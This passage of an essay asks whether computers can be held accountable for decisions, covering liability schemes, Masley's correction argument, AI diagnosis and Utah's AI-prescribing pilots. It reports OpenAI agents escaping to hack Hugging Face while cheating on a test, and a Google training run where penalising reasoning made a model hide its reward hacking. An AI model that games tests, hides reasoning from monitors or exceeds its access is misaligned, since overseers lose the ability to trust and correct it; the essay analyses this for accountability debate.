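A company can also be liable without being at fault. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. Nissenbaum's proposal for strict liability would treat software developers similarly. In *Moffatt*, by contrast, the tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over its chatbot's accuracy. Under strict liability, Moffatt would not have had to show that. The weakness of strict liability is that a company can treat the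 payments as a running cost without changing its conduct.

The details of any such rule are unsettled. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that the law on harm and on agents varies even within the United States. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes sorting cases by how the person and the AI agent worked together. If the agent was only a tool, courts would apply the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings. If the two planned together, courts would look at who had control, as they do with independent contractors. Matthias's problem is likely to be hardest in another category, "autonomous drift", because the user may not have chosen the harmful course and the developer may not have foreseen it.

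### Which organisation has to answer

Even if an organisation should always answer for its computers, several organisations may be involved in one decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man over forty applied for more than a hundred jobs through systems run by Workday, a human-resources software company, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, claiming its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. *From Hire to Fire* reports that the court let the claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. The employers could attribute the screening to Workday's software, while Workday could respond that the employers did the hiring. "Management" in the reversed version could mean the employers or Workday.

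Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have a proposal for cases where it is hard to find anyone responsible. They want to sort AI systems roughly as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. Weinstock told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but someone bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue. The scheme has four categories, which Farrar illustrates with examples.

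| Category | Risk | Accountable owner | Example | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | New York's MyCity chatbot | The owner, who must fix mistakes and compensate people |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps prioritise emergency patients | The owner, under closer regulation |
| Fox | Low | No | An open-source model that thousands of developers have modified | Usually nobody, unless the creator was malicious or extremely careless |
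| Wolf | High | No | Agents that earn money and create more agents | Perhaps nobody under existing law |

The reversed version works well for the first two categories, since both have an owner to hold to account. The boundary between pit bulls and wolves is less clear, because the proposal also considers how responsive a system is to the people using it, and a system can have an owner but not obey them. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Farrar presents this as a version of the wolf scenario. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) treats the same incident as a dog bite: "it's not the dog's fault, it's yours."

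SecureWorld's comparison fits better, since OpenAI built the agents, set them the test and can be sued. But Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents had carried it out. Until then, like someone bitten by a wolf, it had no known owner to hold responsible. A public version of the ownership record that Rosenbacke and colleagues want for every agent would have shortened the search for one.

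A record of ownership would not help if the owner had disappeared or the agents had been copying themselves for years. Under the reversed version, the victim would then have nobody to hold to account. The English dealt with wolves by exterminating them. The literal equivalent for AI would be to stop anyone from releasing such a system, which is a narrower form of the slide's ban.

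## The case that computers are easier to correct than people

Most AI systems have an owner who can watch, change or withdraw them. The blogger Andy Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, argues that this makes the slide "basically incorrect". He was responding to people who had shared the slide after a self-driving Waymo taxi ran over a cat in San Francisco. The post probably dates from late 2025, since a reader's comment describes a crash reported on 15 October that year as a few weeks old.

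Masley thinks that people who say a computer can't be held accountable mean that nobody can socially punish it. He agrees, but he considers punishment only a means to better behaviour or less harm, and often a poor one, because many people still behave terribly after being punished. *Don't let machines make decisions* gives an example that supports his view. Patients in Britain miss 15 million general practice appointments a year, which costs the health service £216 million. A single parent who has no childcare and can't afford a taxi would still miss the appointment even if there were a fine.

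Developers have stronger methods than punishment, which Masley illustrates by imagining people using them on each other. In one example, a company learns that a few of its 20 million representatives have given customers terrible advice, so it kills all 20 million and replaces them with better ones. In another, a driver runs over a squirrel, and somebody studies footage from his car's cameras, then operates on his brain so that he never does it again. These methods would change people's behaviour more reliably than disapproval does, but using them would be "deeply evil and totalitarian". Developers do the equivalent to software all the time without harming anybody.

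### The Waymo comparison

Masley's rough estimate is that human drivers probably run over 75 to 150 times as many animals per mile as Waymo's cars do, but his post does not show the calculation. The estimate is hard to check because few people report hitting a squirrel, and a count for Waymo would be too low if it included only collisions that reached the news. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, human drivers still run over 7.5 to 15 times as many animals.

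Masley's argument that Waymo's cars are easier to correct than human drivers relies on facts other than their low collision rate, which is evidence only that they are safer. A human driver can speed off before anyone reads the number plate, but a Waymo car has the company's name on it. Bad publicity costs the company money, so it has a reason to act, and it can reprogram the cars. By contrast, a drunk driver who kills someone in Florida can eventually drive again if they had no earlier offence. He also points out that OpenAI faces condemnation whenever another ChatGPT user loses touch with reality, while people who draw others into conspiracy theories online can stay anonymous.

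One reader objected that in the Waymo case the company is accountable and the car is not, which seems to support the slide. Masley agreed, and described the car as a "very very visible beacon to the humans who are in charge". His view here is close to that of people who attribute a computer's decisions to the organisation that runs it, but he adds that software is easier to examine and change than an employee.

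### Three meanings of "held accountable"

The disagreement is partly about what "accountable" means. *Don't let machines make decisions* notes that people may call someone accountable because that person can justify their actions, or because others can punish them. Masley uses the word to mean open to correction. Whether the slide's first sentence is true depends on which meaning is intended.

The sentence is true of today's computers if it is about punishment, but false if it is about correction, because developers correct programs every day. A company can delete a program, but as far as anyone knows the program does not suffer or mind. The reader who raised the objection about Waymo compared deleting a program to destroying a contaminated batch of medicine, which nobody would call a punishment. Masley replied that people want this kind of quality control from accountability anyway.

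If accountability means being able to explain a decision, whether a computer can provide it depends on the program. An engineer can point to the rule that made a simple payroll program withhold someone's bonus. A language model can also produce reasons for a decision, but one of Masley's readers warned that these may be a plausible story unconnected with what the model computed. Someone else replied that a self-driving car keeps good evidence, since engineers can look up whether it detected a cat, check the probability it assigned to that detection, and replay the data.

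Such a record may still not show why the car gave the cat a low probability. But an employer can also test a hiring program by putting the same application through it twice, changing only the name, and seeing whether the result changes. Nobody can run this test properly on a person, because a recruiter would remember the application from the first time.

The slide's argument works only if "accountable" keeps the same meaning throughout. If it means open to correction, computers can be held accountable and the first premise is false. If it means open to punishment, the first premise is true, but the argument then depends on a rule that only someone who can be punished may make a management decision. Masley has no reason to accept that rule, since he values punishment only for its effects.

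The fuller definition of accountability, which requires both an explanation and possible consequences, supports the slide's claim. A program has no stake in the consequences, and its explanation may be unreliable, so somebody else has to answer for what it does.

### Who does the correcting

Some of Masley's readers thought he had overlooked how punishment affects people other than the offender. "Fear is load-bearing in society," one wrote. Sending an embezzler to prison may deter other accountants, but deleting a program has no such effect on other programs. This hardly matters for the programs, because a developer who fixes one copy can fix them all. It matters more for the people who run them, because they can profit from a program's misconduct without fear if nobody is held accountable for its decisions.

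Another comment describes a health insurer that wants to deny as many claims as possible. The insurer would struggle to persuade a doctor to help, since the doctor could lose their licence and the correspondence could damage the company. It could instead train an AI model to do this, disguising the aim as a performance target. If the scheme came out, a director or engineer might lose their job and soon find another. One reply said that companies can use any product to avoid personal blame. That is true, but an AI model can also replace a person who could have refused to take part, which a faulty car part does not do.

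The insurer could correct its model at any time, but it doesn't want to. Software is easy to correct for whoever controls it, but a patient whose claim the insurer denied can't retrain the model. An employee may also come to regret a practice and stop, while a program will carry on unless someone changes it.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has changed its software, either. One reader imagined a recruiter called Alice who rejects everyone whose name begins with B. If her employer fires her, people can see that she has gone, but if Alice is a program and the company says it has fixed the program, outsiders need an independent audit to confirm that the new version is different.

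This objection is weak against the Waymo example, because cars hit things in public and the company suffers when they do. It is much stronger against software that hires or fires people, because a rejected applicant sees one rejection and would need to see many to notice a pattern. Organisations make most management decisions in private, so Masley's best example is unlike the decisions the slide is about.

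### A correction that went wrong at Google

Even a company that wants to fix its model may not get the change it intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that included a penalty for "reward hacking", which means scoring well without doing the task properly, such as by altering a test so that faulty code passes. The penalty was accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model wrote out before answering.

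In this kind of training, a grader scores the model's attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If mentioning a shortcut lowers the score, the model can score higher either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them.

The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. During the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start and 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged by the written reasoning alone would have thought the penalty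 was working.

In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so it does not show that Google released a model with this fault. Dragan and Popa gave it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

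Masley's comparison with neurosurgery therefore overstates developers' control. His surgeon finds the fault and repairs it, whereas this training raises a score without anyone choosing how the model changes. It has the same weakness as punishing people, who may respond by hiding what they do. But the episode also supports his argument, because Google could compare the model's reasoning with its solutions throughout training, then check the cause against another run. An employer can't test the effect of a reprimand this way, because there is no second copy of the employee to compare.

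Somebody also has to know what to look for. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, can control what appears in its written reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no test for this ability existed yet.

### What a ban could cost

If a machine makes better decisions than people do, forbidding it to decide harms the people the ban is meant to protect. In medicine, for example, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in the journal *Science* of a system in which several AI agents work like a panel of doctors. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis.

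The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians. If the first pair of rates held in practice, the system would correctly diagnose 47 more of every 100 such patients. The American job seekers who compared imaginary hiring systems valued a human decision about as much as a 20-point cut in wrongful rejections. Patients may have other priorities, but if they weighed accuracy the same way, a 47-point gap would outweigh their wish for a human decision.

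The system had to name the expected diagnosis in simulated cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study. Simulated cases leave out patients who forget symptoms, misunderstand questions or refuse tests, and the many people who see a doctor with nothing seriously wrong. The comparison also disadvantaged the physicians, because specialists or teams normally handle the most difficult cases, and neither took part.

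A hospital could also let the system suggest a diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor, which would satisfy the slide's rule. Patients would lose out when the doctor overruled a correct suggestion, but gain when the doctor caught a mistake. The study's accuracy rates don't measure which would happen more often, and the evidence on human review of hiring software is not encouraging.

The argument from cost is harder to apply to management decisions. A later test often shows whether a diagnosis was right, but reasonable managers may disagree about a dismissal, with no later test to settle it. Somebody has to decide what an accurate dismissal is before anyone can say that a program dismisses people more accurately than managers do.

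### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a middle course, in which a computer gains independence as doctors check its work. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there with an AI system that prescribes for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, upload photographs of their face and check in every week. The system prescribes only treatments applied to the skin, and clinicians take over when a patient needs anything else or isn't improving.

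Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that review becomes lighter in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. KSL describes the middle stage as covering roughly the next 500 patients. Either way, after the 100th patient the system can prescribe before any person has looked at the case. A rule requiring a person to make every such decision would forbid this.

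A few hundred patients can reveal common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100 patients and a 60% chance of not appearing in the first 500. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can catch bad recommendations, but not a reaction that appears only when a patient uses the cream.

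Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) keeps the company answerable. It makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring the system and forbids it from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. The agreement also allows Nolla to share data with outside auditors vetted by the office, which partly answers the objection that outsiders can't verify a company's private fix. The agreement runs for 12 months, so the state can end the experiment by not extending it.

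In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and would then review a random sample of about 10%. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended in a letter that the state suspend the programme immediately. The board complained that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years if nobody reassessed them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

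In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to staged review itself, because human checks become "episodic rather than continuous". Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KSL that members of the licensing board had helped develop the acne pilot.

Acne treatment decisions suit staged review better than many other decisions would. Patients check in every week and can stop using a cream that irritates their skin, so a doctor who reviews the case later can still correct most mistakes. If an employer reviewed a dismissal a month later and found it mistaken, the employee might already have fallen behind on rent or taken a worse job.
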